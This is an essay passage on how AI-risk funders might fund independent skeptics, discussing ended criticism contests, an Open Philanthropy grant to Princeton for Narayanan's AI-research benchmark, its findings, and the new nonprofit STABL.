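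Paying an independent body in advance would also have left the money less exposed to the collapse of FTX, whose founder some critics wanted to investigate. A member of the movement's forum who later asked whether there would be more prizes for criticism understood that the contest had ended because FTX had paid for it.

A long-term post gives a skeptic years to build a case. It also suits people who dislike contests, because they can choose their own question. The funder would still choose whom to appoint, and might prefer a mild critic. If the funder could end the appointment early, a skeptic who wanted to keep the job might also become milder over time.

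No AI risk funder has clearly created such a post. The closest example is a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended to Princeton University for a project led by Narayanan. The grant was $863,143, nearly four times the total prize money in the foundation's 2023 contest, so the foundation was willing to pay a prominent critic of its view of AI a substantial sum. But the grant was for a single project, to develop a test of how well AI can do AI research. Narayanan had applied through a call for proposals on testing AI agents, so the foundation had already chosen the general subject.

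Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues have since published findings on that subject. They gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The team concludes that AI agents cannot yet do such research, but expects AI to keep improving and plans to repeat the test regularly with newer systems. The grant may not have paid for this work, but the findings are relevant to the foundation's view of AI because many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research.

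Kapoor and colleagues will do this testing at STABL, a non-profit research organisation they announced in November 2026. If a cause funder supported STABL for several years and let it choose its own questions, that would be much closer to a lasting post for skeptics than the Princeton grant was.
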